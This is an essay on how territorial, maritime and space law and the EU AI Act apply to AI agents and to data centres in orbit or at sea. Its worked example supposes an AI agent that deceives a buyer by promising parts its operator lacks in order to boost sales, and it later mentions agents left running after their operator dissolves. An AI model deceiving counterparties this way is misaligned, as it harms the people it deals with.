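# Governing AI Systems That Operate Across or Outside National Jurisdictions

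## Why territorial law fits some AI systems badly

Most law is territorial. A state makes rules for the people and things inside its borders, its courts hear disputes about them, and its police and bailiffs act almost only there. Artificial intelligence (AI) strains this arrangement in two ways. Software that acts for people over the internet can operate in many countries in a single day, and companies plan to put some of the computing hardware behind it in orbit or on the open ocean, where no state is sovereign.

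Most of the software in question consists of AI agents, which are systems that take actions, such as running code or making payments, with limited human direction. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, distinguishes them from language models that only produce content on request. An agent receives a goal, makes a plan and uses outside tools to carry it out. It normally has an operator, the person or organisation that runs the system and can change or stop it. The developer of the underlying model and the owner of the servers are often different companies in different countries.

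The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by over 100 experts, treats cross-border harm as a governance problem in its own right, noting that harm may fall in a country that had no part in building or training the system (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Countries acting alone struggle with damage that spills over borders, firms that relocate to avoid strict rules, neighbours that lack the capacity to regulate, and incompatible national standards. But international coordination limits sovereignty, leaves less room for national experiments and can take years to negotiate. It is therefore worth establishing how far the ordinary law of jurisdiction reaches before asking for anything new.

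### Three kinds of jurisdiction and the grounds for claiming them

Jurisdiction is a state's lawful power over people, property and conduct, and lawyers divide it into three kinds. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the power to try cases. Jurisdiction to enforce, as the American Society of International Law (ASIL) presents it, is the ability to induce or compel compliance or to punish non-compliance. A parliament prescribes when it bans a type of fraud, a court adjudicates when it tries someone for it, and an officer enforces when he seizes the money in the offender's bank account.

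A state can have one of the three kinds of jurisdiction without having all of them. Oxman (2007), in *Jurisdiction of States*, gives two examples. A court in a civil case often applies another country's law, and a state may arrest someone for extradition over conduct that its own laws could not have governed.

A state needs some link to a matter to make rules about it. States most often invoke territory, and it is enough that a substantial part of the conduct took place there. The other traditional link is nationality. A state may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they are, although states disagree on whether a company belongs to the state where it is incorporated or the one where it has its seat. Under the effects doctrine, a state may also regulate conduct abroad that causes harm at home. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, an influential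 American summary of the law, requires a "substantial effect", actual or intended.

The remaining grounds are narrower. Under the protective principle, a state may punish foreigners for acts abroad that attack its basic functions, such as forging its currency or passports. Universal jurisdiction allows any state to try certain crimes, wherever they happen and whoever commits them. It began with piracy and may now cover slavery, genocide, torture and war crimes. Some states also claim jurisdiction because the victim was their national, but this remains contested for ordinary crimes.

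Jurisdiction over AI systems almost always rests on territory, nationality or effects. The protective principle might cover an agent that sabotages a government network. The universality principle covers a short list of crimes, which does not include defrauding customers or deleting a company's files.

### The Lotus case

The leading judgment on how far a state's law may reach concerns a collision at sea. On 2 August 1926 the French mail steamer Lotus struck the Turkish collier Boz-Kourt on the high seas in the Aegean. The collier sank, and eight Turkish nationals died. The Lotus helped to rescue survivors and went on to Constantinople. The Turkish authorities there asked the French officer of the watch, Lieutenant Demons, to come ashore and give evidence, then arrested him and the collier's captain. A criminal court sentenced Demons to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds.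 France objected that only the state whose flag the ship flew could try him. The two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice.

The judges divided equally, and in September 1927 the president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey. On enforcement, the Court held that a state may not "exercise its power in any form" on another's territory unless some rule permits it. But it gave states "a wide measure of discretion" to apply their laws and their courts' jurisdiction to acts abroad, provided that they did so from their own territory and no rule forbade it. France therefore had to show that a rule prohibited the prosecution, and the Court was not persuaded that one existed. The Court also considered where the effects occurred. The negligence took place on the French ship and the deaths on the Turkish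 one, which counted as Turkish territory for this purpose. Since the offence required both the negligence and the deaths, both states could try the whole incident.

To illustrate the limit, the Court noted that a warship at the scene would have broken international law by sending an officer aboard the foreign vessel to take evidence. Yet Turkish officials could lawfully question and arrest Demons over the same collision three days later, because his ship had sailed on to Constantinople and he was by then in Turkish territory.

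Judge Loder, a former president of the Court, dissented from a doctrine under which "every door is open unless it is closed". He argued that a state's criminal law could not apply to what a foreigner had done abroad, even if the foreigner later entered that state. Oxman calls it unclear whether a state needs a recognised ground for jurisdiction or only the absence of a ban, but adds that either way it must show a sufficient link to the matter. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea has since displaced the ruling on collisions, leaving such prosecutions to the flag state and the accused's own state, but the law still distinguishes between legislating for conduct abroad and enforcing there.

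Applying the case to software requires care. The harm in the Aegean was physical and fell in one place, whereas most of the controversy over effects, as Oxman notes, concerns economic activity and speech, which can have effects in many states at once. The judges also did not discuss a defendant who neither knew nor should have known that harm would follow in a particular country. That gap matters for AI agents because a firm that tells an agent to find the cheapest supplier may not know which countries the agent will deal with.

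States have still applied their laws to activity abroad. In 2000 a Paris court ordered the American company Yahoo to take steps against the sale of Nazi merchandise on an auction service hosted and mainly used in the United States. Britain has been extending corporate criminal liability to conduct abroad, in areas including bribery, fraud and money laundering. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that this expansion would probably cover offences that AI agents cause or contribute to.

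### One loss, four countries

Suppose a company in Canada builds an AI agent and a data-centre company in Ireland hosts it. A trading firm in Brazil, the operator, runs the agent and instructs it to sell surplus machine parts. To increase sales, the agent promises a buyer in Japan parts that the firm does not have. The buyer pays a deposit and never gets it back. Leaving aside the details of each country's procedure, the three kinds of jurisdiction apply as follows.

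| State | Why it may make rules | Whose case its courts may hear | Whom it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | The developer is Canadian and did the work there | A claim against the developer | The developer, which may still be able to alter or withdraw the agent |
| Ireland | The servers stand on Irish territory | A claim against the hosting company | The host, which can switch the agent off and hand over its records |
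| Brazil | The operator is Brazilian and gave its instructions there | A claim against, or prosecution of, the operator | The operator, its managers and its assets |
| Japan | The loss took effect there | A claim or prosecution based on the loss | Only people and property that are in Japan |

The first three columns contain nothing unusual. In 2007, Oxman described a closely related case, in which a fraudster in one country induces residents of a second to send money to a third. Oxman concluded that territorial jurisdiction exists both where the fraud began and where it was carried out. The difficulty here is that four states may regulate the same transaction, and their rules may conflict.

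The last column shows the problem. Japan has the victim and the clearest reason to act, but if the Brazilian firm keeps no money or staff there, Japan has no direct way to compel it. The buyer can win in Tokyo but must then ask a Brazilian court to enforce the judgment, and a Japanese prosecutor must request extradition. Ireland can have the agent shut down but has little stake in the dispute. Demons sailed into Constantinople, whereas a firm can run an agent without ever entering the country where the agent does harm.

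The buyer's private claim raises further difficulties. *Digital assets and electronic trade documents in private international law*, a project of the Law Commission, the law-reform body for England and Wales, identifies three things a cross-border claimant must establish: which country's courts should hear the case, which country's law applies, and how to enforce the judgment in another country. The traditional answers depend on connecting factors tied to places, such as where a party lives or where the harm occurred. *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy* (2026), a paper from HCCH, the Hague intergovernmental organisation that works on these rules, warns that automated contracting makes the parties hard to locate, and that connecting factors are hard to identify when the contract names no court or law. A 2024 United Nations model law on automated contracting helps somewhat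 by attributing an automated system's actions to a natural or legal person. But a model law is not binding until states adopt it, and as of January 2026 HCCH was only monitoring AI, with no treaty in preparation.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) considers whether an agent could itself work out whose law to follow. The candidates are much the same as in the table: the law of the place where the system operates, where its servers are, where its developer or deployer is based, or where the people it affects are. Someone must also have the authority to choose among them, whether legislators, courts, developers or users. The paper suggests giving systems access to regularly updated databases of each country's law, which they could consult before acting. This would help a Brazilian firm that wants to respect Japanese consumer rules, but a firm that does not care about them would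 leave the database out.

### Four kinds of AI system

The example is fairly easy because all four participants can be identified and located. Cases are harder when one of them moves beyond the reach of any state or disappears.

Existing law can deal, up to a point, with current AI agents that act in several countries and have a known operator. The operator's home state can make arrests, impose fines or seize assets, but it is unclear whether it will do so on behalf of people abroad. Kolt argues that enforcement, like monitoring and the design of incentives, may not be effective against agents whose decisions are hard to interpret and which work at unprecedented speed and scale. Even so, the threat of financial penalties can still influence the firm that operates them.

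Companies are planning data centres in orbit and on the high seas, where no state has territory. Under international law, the state that registers a spacecraft or ship has jurisdiction over it. But police cannot easily reach the hardware, and the registering state may supervise it closely or hardly at all. The operator, its customers and its bank presumably remain on land, so states keep some legal control as long as someone there is answerable for the hardware.

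Territorial law fits copied models even worse. A model's weights are the numbers set in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Bengio and colleagues write that a developer cannot recall weights once it has published them. Hosting platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take copies down, which deters casual users, but a determined person can keep a private copy or post it elsewhere. Safeguards are also easier to remove from such a model, and a developer that later finds a flaw cannot make anyone install the fix. In the example, Canada may still punish the developer for publishing, but it can no longer stop the model by ordering the developer to switch it off. Strictly speaking, territorial law has no gap here, since every copy sits on a machine in some state's territory or under its registration. But stopping all the copies would take action by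 dozens of states, whereas one state could have acted alone before publication.

In the last case, the Brazilian firm no longer exists or never did. Its name may have been false, or it may have dissolved and left the agent running on prepaid servers. Any affected state can still outlaw what the agent does, but if no one can find or reach an operator to obey the law, states can act only through the companies whose services the agent uses.

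The nearest legal work on absent operators concerns blockchains, shared ledgers that many computers keep at once. The Law Commission provisionally proposed in 2025 that some of these systems are so decentralised, or "omniterritorial", that looking for a single applicable law would not produce a just result. A court would instead weigh several factors, including what the parties could legitimately expect. Lehmann (2025), in *Digital Assets and PIL*, called the proposal groundbreaking. The Law Commission's proposals also included a more modest and perhaps more useful idea, a free-standing court order to help victims of theft or fraud obtain information about who took their tokens or where the tokens went. Either idea might extend to stray agents. However, while the first would guide a judge in deciding a case, there would still be no defendant.

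These difficulties can occur together in real systems. For example, if an unknown person runs a copied model on hardware in orbit, neither the developer nor the operator is within reach of territorial law.

### Enforcement, accountability and legitimacy

Three terms need definitions before remedies can be compared. Enforcement means making an operator comply, or leaving it worse off if it refuses. The enforcer can be a state or another body, and can use inducement as well as force. For example, a port enforces a rule when it turns away a ship that broke it, and a company does so when it cancels a contract because the other party broke the rule.

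Accountability means that an identifiable person or organisation has to explain what a system did, put it right, and pay or be punished where that is due. Enforcement can happen without it. If the Irish host shuts down an agent whose operator nobody can trace, the Japanese buyer is no better off. Bengio and colleagues find it uncertain whether existing liability law suits AI, partly because responsibility is spread over developers, application builders, deployers and users. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) proposes that responsibility should follow actual control over models, interfaces and permissions. In the example, responsibility would fall first on the Brazilian firm, and on the Canadian developer to the extent that it can still change the agent. How to trace responsibility across borders is a question the document leaves for further work.

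International law does not fill this gap. States arguably have a duty of due diligence to take reasonable steps to stop agents on their territory from harming people elsewhere. But *Governing AI Agents Globally*, a Just Security article from the non-profit Partnership on AI, points out that no central body enforces such duties, that the UN Security Council is often deadlocked, and that an agent's actions are not directly attributable to a state. Accountability therefore depends on domestic courts, with the same limits that the Japanese buyer faced.

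Legitimacy concerns whether the people an authority binds or otherwise affects agreed to it or had a say in how it works. An authority can be effective without being legitimate. For example, a single company that could disconnect any agent in the world would be a powerful enforcer, but most of the world would have had no part in appointing it.

Since states can seldom use force abroad, whoever wants to govern a distant operator must hold something that the operator needs. Four questions test any mechanism of this sort:

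1. What does it control that the operator needs?
2. Who controls it?
3. Can the operator do without it, or go elsewhere?
4. Who agreed to that authority?

In the Lotus case, Turkey controlled access to Constantinople, which the French ship needed. A mail steamer bound for the city could hardly stay away, though a ship with a freer choice of ports might have. France had given only limited consent. It had agreed in 1923 that principles of international law would settle questions of jurisdiction between the two countries, and it later agreed to let the Court rule, but it had never accepted that Turkey could try French officers for collisions at sea. Territorial control is less effective over the agent in Ireland. The operator needs servers, which the Irish host controls under Irish law and a contract that the operator accepted. But if the host cuts off service, the firm in Brazil can rent servers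 somewhere else.

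## Registering ships, satellites and data centres to a state

If the Brazilian firm moved its agent from Irish servers to a data centre in orbit or in the middle of the Pacific, there would be no host country to switch it off, but the law of the state that registered the data centre would normally apply, at least initially. How effective that law is depends on who may register what, and on what the registering state must do afterwards.

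### The flag and the duties that come with it

The rules for ships are in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS), which has about 170 parties. The United States is not a party, but it accepts most of the convention's navigation rules as customary law. Under article 91, each state sets its own conditions for registering ships, and a ship has the nationality of the state whose flag it may fly. The article also requires a "genuine link" between ship and state, without defining it. Under article 92, a ship sails under one flag only, and on the high seas it is subject to that state's exclusive jurisdiction, with a few treaty exceptions. An owner who switches between two flags for convenience can claim neither nationality, and other states may treat the ship as having none.

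This exclusivity matters most for enforcement, because a foreign patrol generally needs the flag state's consent to board a ship it suspects of wrongdoing on the high seas. In January 2026, American forces seized the tanker Marinera with British support. According to an assessment in Just Security, the lawfulness of the seizure depended mainly on whether the ship had a nationality, and the seizure was hard to justify on the public evidence.

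In return for this protection, article 94 obliges the flag state to exercise effective jurisdiction and control over its ships. It must keep a register, apply its own law to the master and crew, and set rules on seaworthiness, manning and training. Qualified surveyors must inspect each ship, and the state must hold an inquiry after a serious casualty. If another government has clear grounds to believe that a flag state is neglecting these duties, it may report the facts. The flag state must then investigate and take any appropriate action, but the complaining government gains no power over the ship.

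### Open registries and the missing link

These articles do not oblige an owner to register at home. In the 1920s American owners moved ships to Panama's register, some so that they could serve alcohol on board during Prohibition. Liberia opened its register in 1948 under a scheme devised by Edward Stettinius, a former US Secretary of State, and a private company in Virginia now runs the register. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together register more than two-fifths of the world's merchant tonnage, almost all of it for foreign owners. Owners get lower taxes and more freedom in hiring crews. The registering state gets fees from each ship, which give it a reason not to drive owners away, although some of the large open registries do inspect their ships seriously.

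A foreign flag can also hide the owner. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation that traces illicit networks, describes how flags and holding companies in several countries put layers between a ship and the people who profit from it. Investigators can trace ownership only as far as each country opens its company records, and some owners choose countries that keep them closed.

The genuine link requirement could have prevented some of this. An earlier draft of the 1958 Geneva Convention on the High Seas would have let other states refuse to recognise a ship's nationality if the link was absent. The negotiators dropped that provision, and the requirement that survived had "no content", according to an article on Legal Service India. A 1986 UN convention was meant to give it content by requiring the flag state's nationals to have a share in owning or crewing its ships, but too few states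 joined for the convention to enter into force.

The leading case is M/V Saiga No. 2. The Saiga was a tanker that sold fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. A Cypriot company owned it, a Scottish company managed it, a Swiss company chartered it, and its officers and crew were Ukrainian. It flew the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, in the Caribbean. In October 1997 Guinean patrol boats fired on the ship, arrested it outside Guinea's waters and took it to Conakry, where a court convicted the master of customs offences. Saint Vincent brought a claim before the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. Guinea replied that it did not have to recognise the ship's nationality because there was no genuine link between the ship and Saint Vincent.

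In July 1999 the Tribunal rejected this argument and ordered Guinea to pay about $2.1 million. It held that the genuine link is meant to make flag states carry out their duties more effectively, and that other states cannot use it to challenge a registration. It also found that Guinea had not proved that the link was missing. The Tribunal took the same view of the link's purpose in the M/V Virginia G case in 2014. A weak link therefore leaves the flag valid and the ship protected. The flag state still owes every duty in article 94, and other governments can complain if it does not perform them, but they cannot treat the ship as stateless.

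The Tribunal also treated a ship, everything on it and everyone with an interest in its operations as a single unit linked to the flag state, whatever the people's nationality. It did so to decide whether Saint Vincent could claim on behalf of foreign crew and cargo owners. The same reasoning would probably allow the flag state of a floating data centre to claim for the servers on board and for the foreign company that owned them.

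### The register of space objects

Space law also relies on registration, but it makes states answer for private companies in a way that the law of the sea does not. Under article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, states bear international responsibility for national activities in space, including those of private companies, and the "appropriate" state must authorise and continually supervise them. Under article VIII, the state whose registry lists a space object retains jurisdiction and control over it while it is in space. If a company in one country operates a satellite that another country registered, the treaty does not settle which country is the "appropriate" state to supervise the company.

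Under the Registration Convention of 1975, only a launching state may register a space object. A launching state is one that launches the object, procures its launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. Unlike a shipowner, a satellite company cannot pay a fee to register with a country that had nothing to do with the launch. Where several states qualify, they agree on one, which then gives the United Nations the object's designator, the date and place of launch, its basic orbit and its "general function". Every launching state also remains liable for damage under the Space Liability Convention, so a state has some reason to be careful about whose satellites it takes on.

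The limit is imperfect. A company can incorporate in a lenient country and arrange for that country to count as procuring the launch. It can also buy satellites already in orbit, although registration law was designed on the assumption that a satellite would stay with the country that launched it. In 2003 the Netherlands told the United Nations that it was not the launching state of several satellites that the Dutch company New Skies had acquired in orbit, though it accepted responsibility for their operation.

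### What the United States approved for Starmind

The largest test of these rules will be Starmind, a constellation of up to a million satellites that the American company SpaceX plans to operate as data centres. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses commercial use of radio in the United States, approved it on 25 November 2026 in order DA 26-1273. The satellites may occupy six shells between 500 and 1,002 kilometres up (Canales, 2026, *Starmind*). The FCC denied petitions from Amazon's satellite subsidiary Kuiper Systems, the satellite operator Viasat and the American Astronomical Society.

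*FCC Approves Elon Musk's One Million Orbital Data Centers* (Smith, 2026) reports that SpaceX must have one satellite in operation by 25 November 2033, a tenth of the constellation by the same date in 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. SpaceX could therefore satisfy its licence until 2035 with a single satellite. The FCC approved only part of SpaceX's plan. It deferred the request to leave dead satellites in high orbits or in orbit around the Sun, and it accepted the plan for limiting debris only below 600 kilometres, although SpaceX intends to put nearly all the satellites above that height. Canales, who once worked for Viasat, expects a pilot fleet at most. SpaceX's long-term goal would take thousands of launches a year, but US authorities have approved or cleared only about 145 a year for its Starship rocket. Four independent cost models estimate that computing in orbit would cost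 roughly one and a half to more than three times as much as on the ground.

The FCC's conditions concern radio, spacing and timing. CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation* lists spectrum restrictions, interference safeguards and deployment deadlines. Neither Smith nor Canales describes any condition on the computing, such as which models may run on board or what records SpaceX must keep of its customers. The FCC also declined to weigh effects on the environment and astronomy, which it considers outside its jurisdiction.

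This is roughly what one would expect from a radio regulator. According to the order, quoted in David's *SpaceX “Starmind” Constellation* (2026), new space technologies need radio spectrum "to support backup and emergency mission operations". EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan* (2026) adds that lasers will remain the main connection between the satellites. The licence therefore depends on a part of the system that SpaceX intends to use only as a backup. National Law Review's *Bringing Order to Orbit* (2026) had asked in March how far the FCC's authority extends over space activities that use radio less than telecommunications satellites do. A longer version on LexBlog notes that an executive order has told the Department of Commerce to evaluate rules for novel space activities, and that Congress has tried for nearly a decade to pass a broader law.

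None of these accounts identifies the state that will register the satellites. The United States is by far the most likely, since SpaceX is American and launches from American soil, but an FCC licence does not itself register them under the 1975 convention. The State Department keeps the American register. When the FCC licensed a satellite for Reflect Orbital in July 2026, it named the United States as "Administration", a term from radio regulation for the government responsible for a system's use of frequencies.

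A registry entry would reveal little about the AI on board a satellite. The convention requires only a general function for each object, and the United States has long used the same stock phrase for weather and communications satellites. SpaceX plans different versions of the hardware for different orbital shells, according to a February notice from the FCC, but the registry entries need not distinguish between them. A foreign regulator could learn from the register whom to contact about a satellite, but not what it was computing or for whom.

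Starmind is also only one case. The Secure World Foundation, a non-profit that works on space policy, lists nine companies with plans for orbital data centres, and Smith notes that five are American and will need FCC approval for their radio links to the ground. The other four will presumably get their main licences from other governments, under whatever conditions those governments choose.

### Is a floating data centre a ship?

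Panthalassa, a company in Portland, Oregon, that builds wave-powered steel vessels, has the most advanced project at sea. It raised $140 million in May 2026 from investors including Peter Thiel, and TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026) describes plans for 278-foot structures drifting untethered in the Pacific. In August the company was reportedly seeking another $225 million at a valuation of about $2 billion, roughly double its valuation three months earlier (袁, 2026, *马斯克上天之后，AI算力又瞄准了大海*). The vessels are to run AI models on onboard chips and send the results ashore by satellite. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект на воді. У Тихому океані розгорнуть мережу плавучих дата-центрів* (2026), citing the company's announcement, reports that Panthalassa intends to operate them in international waters.

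So far the scale is tiny. The latest prototype, Ocean 3, is 170 feet long and generates about 30 kilowatts, while one rack of Nvidia's GB200 servers draws around 120 kilowatts. Earlier prototypes in 2021 and 2024 tested power generation, computing and navigation. In early December 2026, Ocean 3 reached its last stop before going to sea off Washington State, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast*, which relayed a Wall Street Journal report. Ocean 4, the first commercial model, should follow in 2027 and generate about 200 kilowatts.

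The same report relays a legal claim that the vessel needs no permits because it is neither tethered nor anchored. Whether this is true depends partly on if it counts as a ship or an installation, and UNCLOS defines neither term. Other treaties define a ship to suit their purposes. The main convention on pollution from ships includes floating platforms, while the failed 1986 convention on ship registration covered only self-propelled vessels that carry goods or passengers in international trade.

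American law offers a more developed test. In *Lozman v. City of Riviera Beach* (2013), the US Supreme Court held that a floating home was not a vessel because a reasonable observer would not think it designed to any practical degree for carrying people or things over water. The home had no rudder and could not propel itself. Ocean 3 can steer, and the waves drive it forward, which suggests that it is a vessel. But it will carry little except its own equipment, and it moves to keep operating at sea, not to deliver cargo. An American court could reasonably decide either way. The table shows what each outcome would mean under the law of the sea.

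| Where the unit floats | If it is a ship | If it is an installation |
|---|---|---|
| Territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles from the coast | It may pass through without stopping, but has no right to stay and compute | The coastal state has full control |
| Exclusive economic zone, up to 200 nautical miles | The flag state governs the vessel, but the coastal state has sovereign rights over energy from the water | The coastal state must authorise it and may apply its customs, tax and safety laws |
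| High seas | The flag state has exclusive jurisdiction, with few exceptions | It has no flag under UNCLOS, so its operator's home state must regulate it through the company |

The permit claim looks weakest in the exclusive economic zone. Article 56 of UNCLOS gives the coastal state sovereign rights over the production of energy from water, currents and winds, and the United States claimed the same rights off its own coasts in 1983. A drifting vessel may avoid permits for cables and moorings, but if it generates power 50 miles off Oregon or Chile, the coastal state has a strong argument that its consent is required, even if the vessel counts as a ship. This affects Panthalassa's rivals too. TechSpot reports that the Scottish developer Mocean Energy wants clusters of floating units in regions such as the US West Coast, Chile and Western Australia. DeepGreen, a Massachusetts company whose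 tidal data centres would sit on the seabed, has already applied for federal permits to study sites off Maine and Alaska.

On the high seas, Panthalassa would probably prefer its units to count as ships. An installation would escape a flag state's inspections but would also lack its protection. If a foreign navy towed the installation away, the company's home government could protest, but it could not invoke a flag state's exclusive jurisdiction. A registered ship has that protection, and the Saiga case shows that the ship would keep it even if Panthalassa registered it in a state with which the company had almost no connection.

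Classifying the unit as a ship is also a problem because Article 94 is written for ships with a master, officers and crew, whom a flag state would usually question first after an accident. An autonomous data centre has nobody aboard, and its supervisors may work in an office in another country, where the flag state cannot send inspectors without permission. *Exercising Flag State Jurisdiction over Land-Based Remote Operation Centres* (Halog and Margat, 2025) examines the same difficulty for uncrewed ships.

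### Is there a legal vacuum?

In Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (2026), Joseph Yaffe imagines an American bank that sends its fraud-detection model to a satellite. Twenty minutes later, the satellite passes over a country under US sanctions. Yaffe asks whether the bank has exported its data there, and answers "maybe". If the applicable law depended on which country a satellite was passing over, the satellite would come under dozens of legal systems on every orbit.

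States have no sovereignty in outer space, and a satellite 500 kilometres above Brazil is in space by any definition that governments use. Brazil can regulate the satellite's services to Brazilian customers, but it does not gain jurisdiction over the satellite when it passes overhead. Under article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the satellite remains under the jurisdiction of the state of registry wherever it is in its orbit, and under article VI a state must answer for the company that operates it.

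Data law applies mainly to companies and people, so much of it still applies when data is processed in orbit. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers processing by a business established in the Union, wherever the processing takes place. If a hospital in Munich sends patient scans to an American company for analysis in orbit, the hospital remains bound by the regulation, and the transfer rules apply because the recipient is in the United States, wherever the satellite is. American export regulations also address part of Yaffe's question. They do not count launching a spacecraft or its payload as an export, and they exempt much data that stays encrypted from sender to recipient. It is less clear that they exempt data that the satellite must decrypt to process, and processing data is the purpose of an orbital data centre.

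The more serious gap is in supervision. Article VI requires continuing supervision of private space activity, and a US agency supervises Starmind's radio links, but none of the published conditions requires an agency to supervise what runs on the processors. There is a similar gap at sea. A flag state may apply its whole law on board, but the duties spelled out in article 94 concern hulls, crews and collisions. A state could fulfil all of them without checking whether the ship's AI agents were defrauding people.

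### Two proposals from the law of the sea

Muhammad Rabeet Ali of the University of London wants to prevent the weaknesses of ship registration from being repeated in orbit. In *The Cloud Above the Clouds*, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Ali on Mega-Constellations and Orbital Data Centres* (2026), Ali warns of "orbital regulatory arbitrage", in which a company's choice of registry, rather than its users' location, determines which law governs their data. Ali's remedies include a genuine-link requirement for registration and rules on which law applies to data processed in orbit. The paper draws on recent state practice, including Pakistan's emerging framework for foreign satellite broadband.

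The worry is reasonable, though registry-shopping is harder in space than at sea because only launching states may register satellites. It does not apply to Starmind, which has very close ties to the United States. It would apply more to a smaller company that incorporated in a country with little or no space agency, launched from elsewhere and sold computing worldwide.

For such a company, a genuine link would have to require more than it has for ships. The registering state could require the operator to keep in the country its control centre, its senior managers and enough assets to pay a court judgment, so that local courts could act against both people and property. A link based on where users live would address Ali's concern about data more directly, but a service with users in 150 countries would then be linked to all of them, with no basis for choosing one registry.

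There must also be a consequence when the link is missing. If other states could refuse to recognise the registration, as the abandoned draft for ships would have allowed, the satellite might be left with no state that has a duty to control it. It would be better to leave the registration in place and let other states refuse the operator access to their markets or ground stations until it met the test.

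Yaffe, chief operating and legal officer of Aetherflux, draws the opposite lesson from shipping and wants to strengthen the flag state's jurisdiction. Aetherflux is a space company that would benefit from a single, predictable law. Under the proposed "digital flag state" rule, an American-licensed satellite would count as American soil for data privacy and export control. Other countries' data laws would apply only at the ground stations that send or receive the data, not wherever the satellite passes overhead. To qualify, operators would have to prove cryptographically that their hardware is isolated and that nobody has tampered with it.

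Parts of this are sound. The rule on passing overhead restates what space law already implies, and there is a precedent for treating a satellite as national soil for a limited purpose. Under American patent law since 1990, an invention used on a space object under US jurisdiction counts as used within the United States, unless a foreign state has registered the object or a treaty provides otherwise. Congress could pass a similar law on data without waiting for other countries.

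But such a law would add American jurisdiction without removing anyone else's. Article 92 of UNCLOS makes a flag state's jurisdiction on the high seas exclusive, but article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty does not use the word "exclusive". Even the old idea that a ship is floating territory led to shared jurisdiction in the Lotus case, because the collision involved ships of two flags. An AI agent running on an American satellite can cause a loss in Japan, and Japan will not accept that only the United States has jurisdiction over what happened between uplink and downlink. If it did, a company could change the law over its users' data by changing its registry, which is the arbitrage that Ali fears.

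The cryptographic proof would help a bank check whether its data was safe from intruders, but a regulator could not use it to determine whether the bank's own agent had misbehaved.

### How much control registration gives

Registration gives the operator legal standing. A ship needs a nationality to be safe from boarding, and a satellite company needs a government's permission to launch and to use radio. The state of registry can attach conditions to the nationality or permission it grants, including conditions on computing, and it can fine a company or withdraw its licence. Withdrawal is a weaker threat once the hardware is in place, because a satellite keeps orbiting after its licence ends and a ship that loses one flag may find another.

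In each case one government has control, and some governments supervise better than others. The American authorities could compel SpaceX to shut down a Starmind satellite by going to its offices, so registration is a strong tool if Washington wants to use it. Other governments can ask Washington to act. If the registering state instead runs a small open registry, its officials might be willing to help but have no inspectors and no company executives within their jurisdiction.

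Operators cannot easily avoid registration, but at sea they can choose where to register. A floating data centre that counts as a ship could use any open registry. Operators in space have less choice, because of the launching-state rule and because few countries have launch sites. Panthalassa's successors are therefore more likely than SpaceX's to look for a lenient flag state. Both kinds of operator could also keep the business on land, where every state already has power over the people and money it can reach.

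States agreed to these arrangements in widely accepted treaties, and operators accept a registry's law when they apply to it, but the people affected by the computing have not consented in either way. For example, a model on a Starmind satellite could turn down loan applicants in Lahore or Lyon. Pakistan and France agreed to American jurisdiction over such a satellite when they joined the Outer Space Treaty in the Apollo era, when no one was selling computing from orbit.

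## National AI laws that apply abroad

A government can regulate the company behind an AI system if people in its territory use the system, even if it neither hosts the system nor registers its hardware. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is one of the broadest attempts to do this. It covers companies that have no office, staff or servers in Europe. Earlier European fines on one American firm suggest that some of these companies will not comply.

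### When the EU AI Act covers a foreign company

The EU AI Act distinguishes providers, which develop an AI system or model and market it under their own name, from deployers, which use a system in their work. Article 2 covers providers that place a system or a general-purpose model on the Union market, wherever they are established and whether or not they charge for it. It also covers providers and deployers abroad if "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". This output test applies to AI systems but not to general-purpose models on their own. Neither test depends on where the servers are, so moving them from Ireland to orbit would not change whether a provider or deployer is covered under these tests.

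The output test is meant to stop companies from avoiding the Act by outsourcing. Recital 22 gives the example of a European firm that sends data to a foreign contractor and receives the results of a high-risk system used only abroad. But the recital covers output "intended to be used in the Union", whereas the article requires only that it be used there.

The difference between article 2 and the recital matters for agents. If the buyer of the missing machine parts had been in Germany instead of Japan, article 2, read literally, would cover the Brazilian firm, because the buyer relied on the agent's promise in Germany. The firm could cite the recital and reply that it had told the agent to find buyers and never thought about Europe. Recitals help judges interpret an article but cannot override it, so the literal reading is probably stronger. A court might still hesitate to apply the Act to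 every firm whose agent happens to email someone in Europe, and the Lotus judgment left a similar question open.

The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or those built solely for scientific research. It also exempts many systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under its bans or transparency rules.

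### Which duties apply now

Even a company within the Act's scope may have few duties. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that most agents count as AI systems, but most of the substantive duties apply only to high-risk ones. These are systems that serve as safety components of regulated products, or that companies intend for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards were late. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) points out that the regulation did not suspend duties that already applied.

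| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, and the Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
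| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties in the eight listed areas |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

A foreign developer of a general-purpose model already has duties under the EU AI Act, but a foreign company whose system screens European job applicants has few until December 2027. Most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules for them take effect will stay exempt until their design changes significantly, which gives providers a reason to launch early.

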